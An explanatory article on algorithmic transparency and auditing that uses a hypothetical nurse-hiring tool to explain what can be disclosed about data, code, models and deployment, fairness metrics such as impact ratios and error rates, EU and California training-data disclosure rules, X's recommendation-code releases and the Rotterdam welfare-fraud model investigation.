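# Algorithmic transparency and auditing: what can be disclosed about data, models and pipelines, and what an audit can establish

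## What transparency, explanation and audit mean

Algorithmic transparency means that people outside the team that built an automated system can get information about its data, code, model and use. An algorithm audit is a systematic assessment of such a system against a stated claim, standard or expectation, most often about fairness or accuracy. Both ideas concern systems that sort people or content, such as those that rank job applicants, score borrowers, estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, or choose what appears in a social media feed. Concern about such systems goes back at least to the automated scoring of consumer credit in the 1970s.

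Legislators have since turned both ideas into legal duties. The European Union's AI Act includes requirements for technical documentation and performance logs (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025, *Can AI be Auditable?*). Since 2023, New York City has barred employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) uses this law as its main case. How much such duties can achieve depends on exactly what a company must reveal and which part of the system is tested.

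### One hiring tool, from data to decision

Suppose a software company, the developer, builds a tool that scores job applications, and a hospital, the deployer, uses it to choose which nurses to interview. The developer starts with data on several thousand past applications, including whether each applicant got the job and, if so, how managers later rated them. Training code then fits a model to this data by adjusting the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until its scores track the past ratings. The finished model takes a new application and returns a score between 0 and 1.

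The model is one of several components the hospital uses. Other software extracts the text of each CV, sorts the applicant into a job category and drops anyone without a nursing licence. The hospital sets a cut-off score, say 0.6, and a recruiter reads the applications that reach it and decides whom to invite. The pipeline is this whole chain, from the collection of data to the recruiter's decision. Information about each stage can be disclosed, and different people have a use for it.

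| Stage | What the developer or deployer could disclose | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The source of the records, who is in them, what counted as a good hire; or the records themselves | The public, for a summary; a regulator or auditor, for the records under confidentiality |
| Training code | The source code, the goal that training pursues, the settings | Auditors, regulators and other specialists |
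| Trained model | The parameters, or only the chance to submit applications and see scores | Auditors and researchers |
| Deployed system | The fact that the tool is in use, its version, filters and cut-off, and its results by group | Applicants, the public, regulators |
| Human decision | The recruiter's instructions, how often recruiters overrule the tool, the reasons in a particular case | The applicant, for her own case; a regulator, for the logs |

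Hayes, van de Poel and Steen define transparency as being of something, for someone and for some purpose. They add that the information has to be understandable and relevant as well as available. A file of two hundred million parameters would not help a rejected nurse. The training records would be very useful to an auditor, but they contain other people's career histories. *Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality* (2019) describes this tension between open data and the privacy of the individuals in a dataset. Publishing the dataset's statistical properties and the method used to produce it can partly resolve the tension.

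An outsider can also learn less about the tool's behaviour from the early stages than one might expect because, as Cen and Alur argue, the same training data can yield many different models, depending on the learning algorithm, the settings and the random numbers used to start training. The developer could train twice on identical records and get two models that agree about most nurses but not all. The code without the data doesn't determine the model's behaviour either. Only the trained model does, but an outsider can't learn from it why the developer built it that way, which matters wherever intent is legally relevant.

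The trained model is only one part of the system. If the hospital raises the cut-off from 0.6 to 0.7, different people get interviews even though the model's parameters stay the same, and the developer may never hear of the change. Cen and Alur observe that the New York rules leave open whether a bias audit should cover only the tool or the whole decision process around it.

### Transparency without explanation, and the reverse

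Explainability is the degree to which people can account for a system's outputs in terms a person can understand. It is easy to confuse with transparency, but a system can have either one without the other.

A tool can be fully transparent and still unexplained. Suppose the developer publishes everything: the records, the code and every parameter of a large neural network, a type of model that computes its score by passing numbers through many layers of weighted sums. Anyone can download it and reproduce any applicant's score exactly, but the tool is still unexplained if nobody can say in ordinary words why one nurse scored 0.58 and another 0.63.

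Instead of the network, the hospital could use a secret scorecard that gives 20 points for a specialist qualification and 5 for each year of ward experience, with 40 points needed to pass. It could send every rejected nurse a letter with reasons, such as that she has two years' ward experience and no specialist qualification. Each decision would then have a clear explanation, but the system would still be closed. The nurse would know what to improve, but she couldn't check that the letter matched the scorecard or that the hospital applied the same scorecard to everybody. With the published network, by contrast, a researcher could run thousands of applications through it and look for bias, but the nurse would learn very little about her own rejection.

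Neither case provides a justification for the decision. *All you need is…. justification* (Muralidharan and Savulescu, 2026) argues that much of what people want from transparency is "justifiability", an understanding of why the decision is *correct*. The letter lists the facts that lowered the nurse's score, but it doesn't show whether years on a ward predict good nursing. A hospital could accurately explain a score even if its scorecard were useless for identifying good nurses. Several legal systems give people some right to an explanation, and it matters which of these things the right covers.

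Usage varies a good deal. The OECD's *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* acknowledges that the term has no universally accepted definition. In the narrowest reading it means published source code. A more useful scheme comes from *Transparency of What?*, which divides transparency into four forms:

- Use transparency discloses what an algorithm is for and where it operates. The hospital tells applicants that software scores them.
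- Data transparency covers the sources, processing and quality of the data, such as the fact that the past applications all came from two city hospitals.
- Model transparency concerns how the model functions: which inputs it takes, and how it turns them into a score.
- Decision transparency gives the rationale behind a decision, as the nurse's letter does.

The last of these is another name for explanation, and many techniques for explaining AI systems aim to provide either it or model transparency. So the "transparency" promised in a law or by a company may mean reasons, documents or only a notice on a website.

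*Contextual Trust* (2023), drawing on work by Creel, instead distinguishes the rules a system follows (functional transparency), the code that carries them out (structural transparency), and what happened on a particular occasion (run transparency). Run transparency requires logs of the input data, the hardware and the output. These logs are easy to overlook, but if the hospital kept no record of the text the software extracted from a nurse's CV, she cannot use the source code to check whether the software misread it.

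### What counts as an audit

Broadly defined, an audit evaluates a system against an expectation. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, quotes a 2026 book, *Auditing AI*, which describes evaluating the "core claims, expectations, or standards pertaining to an AI system". Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, also require that the auditors be separate from the engineers who built the system, though they may work for the same company, and that the audit aim at accountability, meaning that it should inform a judgement with consequences for somebody. Under this narrower definition, a product team's check of its own work does not count as an audit, though it is useful.

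Some researchers use the word "audit" more narrowly. In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), Danaé Metaxa, who co-wrote *Auditing AI*, describes audits as probing a system and measuring its outputs without direct access to its internals. Metaxa contrasts this with a financial audit, in which the company has to hand over its books. Most outsiders have had to work without such access, but it would be odd to make that part of the definition, since an examiner who can see the internals is surely still auditing.

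In an internal audit, the organisation that builds or uses the system examines it itself. In an external audit, people outside that organisation do the work, with or without its cooperation. Standard papers differ on how to classify an outsider whom the company hires. Cen and Alur call a hired outsider "external" and reserve "third-party" for regulators, journalists and others whom the company does not hire. Birhane and colleagues count anyone with a contract as "internal", including the independent auditors that EU law requires large online platforms to use. An accountancy firm that a hospital pays to examine its hiring tool is therefore external under the first definition and internal under the second. Who pays, who chooses the questions and who may publish the answer matter more than the label.

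Auditors also differ in how much access they have to the system. With black-box access, they can only submit inputs and see outputs. The auditor of the hiring tool could send in a CV, change the name from Daniel to Danielle, send it again and compare the scores. With white-box access, auditors can inspect the model's parameters and internal computations. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) also count being able to fine-tune the model, which means training it further to see what changes, as white-box access. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car; an auditor who has the parameters can also examine every component.

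Casper and colleagues call the range between the two grey-box access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) divides this range into levels. At the lowest level, the auditor sees only the model's final output. At the next, the auditor sees the raw score behind that output, and then the intermediate numbers in the network's layers, one layer at a time from the output back towards the input.

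None of these levels of access covers a model's training data, internal test results and related documents. Casper and colleagues call access to those "outside-the-box" access. It is separate from the other levels, so an auditor might be allowed to read every design memo but not to run the model.

### What an audit is for

Audits serve different purposes, which require different methods. One purpose is to find faults. The developer's testers might look for any kind of application that the tool handles badly, such as CVs from nurses who trained abroad. They do not need a representative sample, because a single clear failure is a useful result. If they find no faults, the tool may still have some that other testers or other cases would reveal.

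Checking compliance is a narrower task, because a rule specifies what to measure. New York's rules require figures by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. An auditor can report those figures correctly without checking whether the tool picks good nurses.

An auditor may also test a public claim. If the developer advertises that its tool "selects men and women at equal rates", that claim is the standard, and an outsider can check whether the tool meets it even where no law applies.

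Finally, an audit can inform the people affected by a system, so that they can contest a decision or avoid the tool. This is perhaps the hardest purpose to serve, because applicants need results for people like themselves, from the version of the tool that scored them, in words they can follow. A compliance report that gives one figure for all women across forty employers is of little use to a nurse applying to one hospital. Whatever the audit's purpose, someone other than the auditor has to act on the result. As Diakopoulos stresses, an audit produces information but does not by itself hold anyone to account.

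### The figures in a fairness audit

Most fairness audits are based on a few simple quantities. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply to the hospital, and the tool selects 50 of the men and 40 of the women for interview.

A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable outcome. Here it is 50/100 = 0.5 for the men and 40/100 = 0.4 for the women. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two rates, 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, so for the women it is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The gap can shrink while the ratio stays the same. If the tool had selected only 5 of the 100 men and 4 of the 100 women, the ratio would still be 0.8, but the gap would be 0.01.

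An impact ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb. The ratio in the example is exactly 0.8, and with one woman fewer it would be 0.78. The rule comes from federal guidelines on employee selection, which the US Justice Department concluded in June 2026 are unconstitutional. The federal personnel office, OPM, has removed references to them from its own regulations. The law firm Ogletree reported that the agency that enforces employment discrimination law planned to issue a final rescission of the guidelines in November, to take effect in January 2027. Impact ratios are still calculated, since New York's rules require them independently of the federal guidelines.

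It matters at which point in the pipeline the auditor takes these figures. Goyal and colleagues define the demographic parity gap as the difference between two groups' *average model predictions*:

gap = | average of f(x) over group 1 − average of f(x) over group 0 |

Here f(x) is the model's output for applicant x. If the output is a yes or no, counted as 1 or 0, a group's average output is its selection rate. If the output is a score, groups with the same average can have different selection rates. For example, if two men score 0.3 and 0.7 and two women both score 0.5, both groups average 0.5, so the gap in average scores is zero. But with a cut-off of 0.6, one of the two men gets an interview and neither woman does.

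Unlike these quantities, error rates take account of who would have been good at the job. Suppose that 60 of the 100 men could do the job and 40 could not, and that the 50 men the tool selected were 45 who could and 5 who could not. The false negative rate is the share of capable applicants the tool rejects, 15/60 = 0.25. The false positive rate is the share of applicants who could not do the job but whom the tool selects anyway, out of all those who could not do it, 5/40 = 0.125. An auditor would compute both rates for the women too and compare them with the men's. This is difficult in hiring because the hospital rarely finds out how the people it rejected would have performed.

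Calibration applies to the scores themselves, when they are meant as probabilities. A tool is calibrated if about 70 per cent of applicants who score 0.7 can do the job, and the same holds for every other score. It is calibrated across groups if this is true for men and women separately; otherwise the same score can imply a different probability for a man than for a woman. A tool can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, and in some circumstances this is unavoidable.

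### Five views

People hold five competing views on how outsiders should learn about such a system. Advocates of disclosure want developers and deployers to publish the data, the code, the model and the facts of its use. Advocates of explanation want reasons for each decision, such as the nurse's rejection. Others favour testing from outside, because they trust what a system does more than what its makers write about it. Others favour examination from inside, because they think inputs and outputs alone leave too much hidden. Sceptics doubt that audits, as companies and regulators arrange them in practice, deserve the confidence people place in them. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of forensic DNA software, uses the term "audit washing" for a poor audit that lends credibility to a defective system. Much of the disagreement is about questions that evidence can at least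 partly settle: whether the auditor sees the same system that users do, what a figure like 0.8 shows about fairness, how long a result stays true as systems and populations change, and what audits have achieved where the law requires them.

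## The case for disclosing the data

The main argument for disclosing training data is that mistakes in the data tend to become mistakes in the model's output. For example, a hospital's hiring tool might learn to score nurses from past applications. If the developer collected applications only from two city hospitals, the model will have learned little about rural nurses. If managers' ratings define a good hire, the model will reproduce the managers' preferences, including any dislike of part-time staff. If the developer removed applications with employment gaps because they were awkward to process, the model will have been trained on very few nurses who took years off to raise children. An outsider who tests the finished tool might notice that certain nurses get low scores, but couldn't tell from the scores alone which of these problems is the cause, and each needs a different fix.

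Other people have a stake in the data regardless of how the tool uses it. Developers train large language models mostly on text from the web. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) lists several groups with an interest in that data: copyright holders, people whose personal data was used in training, companies that build on a model and want to judge how diverse its data is, and researchers.

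### A fault in eight records

Suppose the training data for the hiring tool covered eight nurses whom hospitals had already hired. The label is the outcome the model learns to predict, here whether the nurse was a good hire. The developer's software sets it to 1 if the manager rated the nurse 4 or 5 at the annual review, and to 0 otherwise.

| Nurse | Sex | On the review date | Manager's rating | Label |
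|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Woman | At work | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | Woman | At work | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | Woman | On parental leave | blank | 0 |
| 4 | Woman | On parental leave | blank | 0 |
| 5 | Man | At work | 5 | 1 |
| 6 | Man | At work | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | Man | At work | 4 | 1 |
| 8 | Man | At work | 2 | 0 |

A prose summary might read, "Records of four women and four men from two hospitals, labelled according to their managers' ratings." That is accurate but doesn't reveal the labelling error. Statistics by group would show that 2 of 4 women (50 per cent) and 3 of 4 men (75 per cent) were labelled good hires, which a reader could easily take for a real difference in performance. Only the records show that the two women labelled 0 had no rating. They were on leave, and the software counted a missing rating as a poor one. Among the nurses who did get a rating, 2 of 2 women and 3 of 4 men were labelled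 good hires, which reverses the order. Eight people are far too few to compare men and women, but a model trained on thousands of records like these would learn to mark down applicants who resemble nurses who take leave.

### From a summary to the full records

A structured questionnaire might have caught the blanks. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed one in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), on the idea that whoever creates a dataset should answer a standard set of questions about it. The questions fall into seven groups:

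- Motivation: why did the creators make the dataset, and who paid for it?
- Composition: what does each record represent, how many are there, and is any information missing from them?
- Collection: how did the creators acquire the data, over what period, and directly from the people concerned or through third parties? Did those people know and consent, and can they withdraw?
- Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling: what did the creators remove or change, how did they treat missing values, and did they keep the raw data?
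- Uses: what has the dataset served for already, and could anything about its make-up lead to unfair treatment in future uses?
- Distribution: who outside the organisation will receive it, and on what terms?
- Maintenance: who hosts it, who corrects errors, and how can a user reach them?

Gebru and colleagues recommend reading all the questions before collecting any data, while the answers can still change the plan. In the nurses' case, an honest answer about missing values would have exposed the fault, but only if the developer had noticed the blanks and somebody had filled in that part of the form. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025), a study of public dataset repositories, found that documentation was most complete on uses and motivation and least complete on collection and processing. So dataset creators tend to skip the questions that would reveal a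 bad label.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, distinguish documents about the data from access to the data, and match each to the purposes it can serve. The table below adapts their scheme.

| What the developer discloses | What a reader can check | What the reader still cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| Prose summary | Which broad kinds of source the developer admits to using | Whether a given person or work is in the data |
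| Datasheet | How the developer collected, labelled and cleaned the data, by its own account | Whether the account is true |
| Statistics by group | How many people of each group there are, and how their labels differ | Why the labels differ |
| Searchable index | Whether a particular name, page or book is in the data | Faults that nobody thinks to search for |
| Random sample of records | How common a fault or a type of content is | Rare faults |
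| Full records | All of the above | Why the developer chose these data, and what training made of them |

Illustrators need at least the index to find out whether a developer used their drawings, while an auditor needs a large random sample or the full records to check whether the data represent the population. Shen and colleagues point out that no current policy gives individuals a way to query the data. They call this kind of mismatch between a law's aims and the disclosures it requires a "specification gap".

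### The EU's summaries

Since August 2025, any developer that releases a new general-purpose AI model in the EU (one that can do many different tasks, like those behind ChatGPT) has had to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. Developers of older models have until August 2027. Under the Commission's mandatory template, the developer reports the amount of text by ticking one of three broad bands: under 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more. It must name each public dataset that makes up more than 3 per cent of all the public data of its kind used in training. For web pages it collected itself, it must list the top 10 per cent of domain names by amount of content, or a smaller share if it is a small firm. For data licensed from copyright holders, it need only confirm that such data exist and whether they are text, images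 or something else. It can keep secret the proportions in which it mixed data from different sources.

A few of these terms were unclear from the start. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported that developers could not tell whether to calculate the top 10 per cent separately for each type of content or across all content. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises the duty, can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but it will not check whether a specific work is in the data.

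For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for published summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model, and scored all five on up to 242 points. Apertus, a Swiss public-interest model, got an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness to people with rights to enforce. The Phi-4 document got a D and an F. Its answer to whether Microsoft had trained on public data was that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

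Most of the large developers published something as enforcement approached. Blankvoort and Pandit's group at Trinity College Dublin reviewed 38 public summaries in the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The typical grade was a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. No developer had listed the websites it crawled, although the template requires this. Most developers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but didn't state which of its dated versions they had used, so nobody could look up which pages were in it. Some wording left unclear whether a developer had done anything. Microsoft, for example, wrote that it "may use" certain steps to filter illegal content.

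By early December 2026 the AI Accountability Lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had 80 summaries and a list of 46 models that seemed to lack a required one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a C+ and a D+, while the French company Pleias had the only pair of A+ grades. The scorers treated optional fields as compulsory, so a C does not by itself mean that a developer broke the law. They also graded the summaries without examining the data, so an A doesn't establish that a summary is true. And the template requires so little about licensed data that Bria, an image model trained only on such data, got an A for usefulness while disclosing relatively little. The missing domain lists are stronger evidence of non-compliance than the grades, because they don't depend on scoring.

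The AI Office could begin enforcing the duty on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the recipients included developers that had not published the form. Such requests come before any formal investigation.

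### California's law and the xAI case

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems (those that produce text, images or other content) to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on twelve topics. These include the data's sources, whether the data contain copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned them. The law provides no template for the summary. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) describes OpenAI's filing as a list of broad categories: public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. Copyright holders cannot tell from the filing whether the data include their work. Orr also cites Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard of large developers, which in December 2025 ranked training data among the most opaque parts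 of AI systems.

Weak enforcement and the risk of copyright suits give developers a financial reason to disclose as little as possible. Shen and colleagues note that AB 2013 assigns no agency to enforce it, and that the likely route, California's unfair competition law, carries penalties of at most $2,500 per violation. A detailed filing could help a copyright holder sue for far more.

xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued to stop the law in December 2025. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported, and argued that it also compels speech in violation of the First Amendment. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case proceeds, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. An appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that refusal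 on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* No court has yet finally decided whether the law is constitutional. Meanwhile xAI has published summaries for some Grok models under the EU's rules, so it can evidently write one without giving away its recipe, though the AI Accountability Lab gave the summary for Grok 4.5 only a C on both counts.

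### Open training data and tracing

A few developers publish the training data itself. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, releases its OLMo language models together with the trillions of tokens of text it trained them on. Anyone can count how often a topic comes up, search for a name or test a filter. The institute's tool OLMoTrace takes an answer from the model, finds long runs of words that appear word for word in the training text, and displays the documents that contain them. The search takes seconds because the tool uses a sorted index of every position in the text, so finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary.

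A match between a model's output and a document proves that the words are in the training data. It doesn't prove that the model got them from that document, since the same sentence may occur in thousands of others, or that it needed any of those documents to produce them. Shen and colleagues describe an experiment by Liu and others in which language models reproduced passages by piecing together fragments, although the training data contained none of the passages' word sequences of a given length. To show that a document caused an answer, a researcher would have to retrain the model without it and compare the results, which is prohibitively expensive for a large model. Cheaper methods only estimate the effect.

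The absence of a match is also weak evidence, because the model may have learned from a paraphrase or a translation. Outsiders have even less evidence about a closed model. If an author cannot get it to reproduce her novel, the developer may still have trained it on the novel, since a model can memorise text and still rarely produce it.

Even with full openness, outsiders must trust that the published text is the text the developer used. Researchers can test this by comparing how well the model predicts the published documents and similar ones from elsewhere, and some are working on cryptographic proofs. Omissions are harder to detect because the tester has to guess what is missing. In a copyright case against it, Meta identified nine magazine issues over 17 years as training material. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* quotes the judge as saying this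 "seems rather fanciful to me".

### Objections and replies

Privacy is the most serious objection to publishing records like the nurses'. Removing names would not be enough, because a ward, a qualification and two dates of employment may identify a nurse to her colleagues. One answer is restricted access, in which vetted researchers examine the records on a secure computer and take away only results. National statistics offices have long handled tax and health records this way, and such access would have been enough for researchers to find the blank ratings.

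Another reply is to publish counts with random noise added, a method called differential privacy. Adding or removing one nurse changes a count by at most 1, so if the developer adds noise from a Laplace distribution (a bell-like curve with a sharp peak) of scale 1/ε, one nurse's presence can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy and more noise. With ε = 1 the average error is about 1, which hardly matters for a count of 3,000 women but could make a count of three nurses from a small minority useless, and small groups are often the ones an auditor most wants to examine.

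The objection that disclosure exposes developers to copyright claims is weaker in principle. A developer's fear of being sued is hardly a reason to keep potential claimants uninformed, and the EU adopted its summary requirement partly so that they could enforce their rights. The fear does explain why developers rarely disclose voluntarily. Disclosure may also help creators less than they hope, because knowing that their work was used will not give them a claim if courts decide that training on copyrighted work is fair use.

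Trade secrets deserve more weight, because how a developer selects and mixes its data can be a competitive advantage. But a developer can list its sources without revealing the mixture, which the EU's template already protects. If an auditor needs the details, the developer can share them in confidence.

An auditor can sample a dataset that is too large to read. If 5 per cent of 1,000 randomly chosen documents contain personal details, the true share is very probably between about 3.6 and 6.4 per cent, whether the whole collection has a million documents or a billion. A sample that small will almost certainly miss a fault that affects one document in a million. To find such a fault, the auditor would need an index and a good guess about what to look for. The auditor also has to draw the sample, because the developer could pick the clean parts. Somebody then has to keep sampling over time.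 Shen and colleagues recall that when US food regulators tested random products in 1994, they found that 48 per cent misstated their vitamin A and C content, and that the regulators later stopped checking labels by random sampling.

Even complete data leave some questions open. Orr argues that a list of a dataset's contents doesn't explain why the developer chose them or which alternatives it rejected. Shen and colleagues add that representative data are neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. For example, a developer with too few records from rural nurses can give those records more weight during training, but that correction would be in the training code, not in the data.

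## The case for disclosing the code, the model and its use

An outsider might want to see more than the data. The developer of the hospital's hiring tool also chose what the model should predict and when it was good enough to sell, and the hospital chose the cut-off. To check these choices, advocates of disclosure ask for the training code, the trained parameters, documentation of the model, and records of the deployed system. Companies that call a system "open" often mean only one of these.

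Training code shows what the developer optimised the model for and how they processed the data. In the example of the nurses on parental leave, a reader could find the line that turns a blank rating into a 0 without seeing any records. But they couldn't tell from the code how many ratings were blank or how the finished model scores anyone.

Disclosing the trained parameters lets outsiders run the model. A researcher can then score an application, change one detail and score it again, as often as she likes, without the developer knowing what she is testing. This establishes how the model behaves on those inputs, but she needs realistic applications to learn anything useful about how it treats real applicants.

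Documentation is the developer's own account of the model's purpose, test results and known weaknesses. A reader can look for gaps in it and hold the developer to it, but can't confirm a reported error rate without repeating the test.

Records of the deployed system cover the cut-off, the version in use on a given date, the number of people scored, and the errors that users reported. Only these records connect the model to what happened to a particular person. If a nurse who scored 0.65 in April can see from the hospital's log that the hospital raised the cut-off from 0.6 to 0.7 in March, she can work out that she would have got an interview under the old cut-off, though she still has to trust that the log is complete.

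### Model cards and public registers

The best-known documentation format is the model card, a one- or two-page document that accompanies a trained model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). It has nine parts, shown here with invented entries for the hiring tool.

| Part of the card | What the developer records | Entry for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
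| Model details | Who built the model, when, its version and type | Version 2.1, a neural network, March 2026 |
| Intended use | The uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses it rules out | Choosing nurses to interview; unsuitable for promotions |
| Factors | Groups and conditions across which performance may vary | Sex, age, country of training, CV format |
| Metrics | The performance measures and cut-offs, and the reasons for them | False negative rate at a cut-off of 0.6 |
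| Evaluation data | The test data and why the developer chose them | 2,000 applications to five hospitals |
| Training data | The same for the training data, as far as the developer can share it | Past applications to two city hospitals |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | False negative rate for women over 50 |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, steps taken against them | Low scores after career breaks |
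| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns and further tests | No rural hospitals in the test data |

The quantitative analyses are the most useful part for an auditor. Mitchell and colleagues drew up a sample card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. When the model labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than it was for other groups. An average over everybody would have hidden this difference. But a card can only report tests that the developer ran. It also describes the model, not how it is used, so the card would stay the same if the hospital started using the tool for promotions.

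Public registers are meant to show how public bodies use algorithms. The Dutch government opened its algorithm register in December 2022. An entry typically gives the public body responsible, the system's purpose, its legal basis, the data it uses and staff's role in the decision. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which dates from 2021, specifies a short plain-language summary and a longer record covering the supplier, the data and any risk assessments. Neither normally includes the code or the model. Residents and journalists mainly learn from an entry that a system exists, so they know what to ask for.

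Coverage has been poor. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems across 70 central government organisations and found only about 5 per cent of them in the register. The UK government made its standard compulsory for central departments in February 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that they had published only 33 records by January 2025. With so few entries, a missing record is weak evidence that a public body doesn't use an algorithm.

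### X's code releases

X, formerly Twitter, has published more of its recommendation code than any other large social network. Elon Musk, its owner, wrote in March 2023 that outsiders would be able to determine "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". The core of the system is a simple sum. For each post, a model predicts the probability that the user will like it, reply to it, and so on, and X multiplies each probability by a weight:

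score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

In 2023 X published a set of weights under which a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, an analysis from CSMaP, New York University's social media research centre, called the release "highly redacted". X did not publish the data or the trained model that predicts how likely a user is to reply to a post or like it.

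In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined X's code as updated in September 2025. The repository has about 615,000 lines, so they started from the finished feed and traced each decision back through the code until they found its source or reached something X had not released. They found 13 such dead ends. In one example, they traced how a paying user's reply is scored for a viewer who doesn't follow that user. The code shows that the reply must be less than 48 hours old and that two multipliers of 0.75, one for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow and one for replies, together cut its score to 0.5625 of the original. X can override both multipliers in the live system. The model that predicts engagement runs on a service outside the release, and all 30 weights appear in the code as 0.0, which would give every post a starting score of zero.

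X's language model, Grok, labels posts as spam or low quality, but the release includes neither its instructions nor definitions of those labels. Old code can also mislead readers. The 2023 version multiplied paying users' scores by 4 for their followers and by 2 for other people. Remnants of these boosts are still in the 2025 repository, but Bekavac and Mayer checked which code the feed could reach and found that the boosts no longer run. Paid status is now an input to the ranking model, and outsiders cannot tell from the release how much it matters.

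X published a rewritten system in a new repository in January 2026. Researchers were unimpressed, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). X withheld the weights "for security reasons", and it did not release the trained model or its training data. In May it added a pipeline that outsiders can run from start to finish, according to the release notes in xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026). In July Musk promised to open the entire codebase and invite third parties to check that the live system matches it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

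The release that followed in August made the public codebase 10 to 15 times larger and included the weights and many of the filters, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X also began rolling out a tool that lets regular posters download any labels X has put on their account or posts. An anonymous guide to the release, *What's missing* (2026), lists what X still withheld, including the ranking model's live parameters, some of the instructions for labelling content, and the advertising auction. If that list is right, outsiders can run the ranking code but can't reproduce anybody's real feed.

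The published weights are still useful because they let outsiders follow changes. Peter Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on a predicted "not interested" response went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by early December, while a like was worth 0.708. If only those two signals counted and the like stayed at 0.708, a post with a 7 per cent chance of a like and a 0.1 per cent chance of "not interested" would score 0.0496 − 0.0432 = 0.0064 in August and 0.0496 − 0.0557 = −0.0061 in December. Changing one number in a settings file would therefore turn its score from slightly positive to slightly negative. Mick also found that the final switch for another new rule was missing from the public code, so he couldn't confirm that the rule was live.

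### The Rotterdam welfare model

Journalists got much less code from the city of Rotterdam, but they learned more about how its system behaved. Lighthouse Reports (2023), a non-profit newsroom, described a model that the city built with the consultancy Accenture and used from 2017 to 2021 to decide which of its about 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The model took 315 inputs, including age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' comments on a person's appearance. It ran each person through 500 decision trees, each of which asked up to nine questions, such as whether the person is a woman. Each new tree corrected errors left by the previous ones, and the trees' combined output became a risk score between 0 and 1. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers a year.

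Lighthouse Reports sent information requests to governments across Europe and spent nearly two years getting what it needed. Rotterdam first handed over the training code, the list of inputs and its own evaluations, and eventually the trained model. It withheld the training data on privacy grounds and sent charts of each variable instead. The journalists then found the real records, without names, in the source code of the file that displayed the charts. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, observed that Rotterdam was more forthcoming than most municipalities, even without this accidental disclosure.

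With the model and realistic records, the journalists could run an experiment. They made two copies of the dataset, set everyone's sex to male in one and female in the other, and changed nothing else. They scored both copies and counted how many people in each passed the high-risk threshold, which they set at the top tenth of scores in the original data. The model flagged people 1.25 times as often in the female copy as in the male one. Changing sex alone from male to female raised the average score by almost 0.02, but in the unaltered data women's average was only 0.01 higher than men's, because other differences between the men and women partly offset the effect.

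They repeated this for the other inputs and for combinations of them. The model flagged people about 2.2 times as often when their records showed poor Dutch language skills as when they showed good ones. When they changed everyone's record to describe a migrant mother, the model flagged people more than five times as often as when they changed it to describe a single Dutch man.

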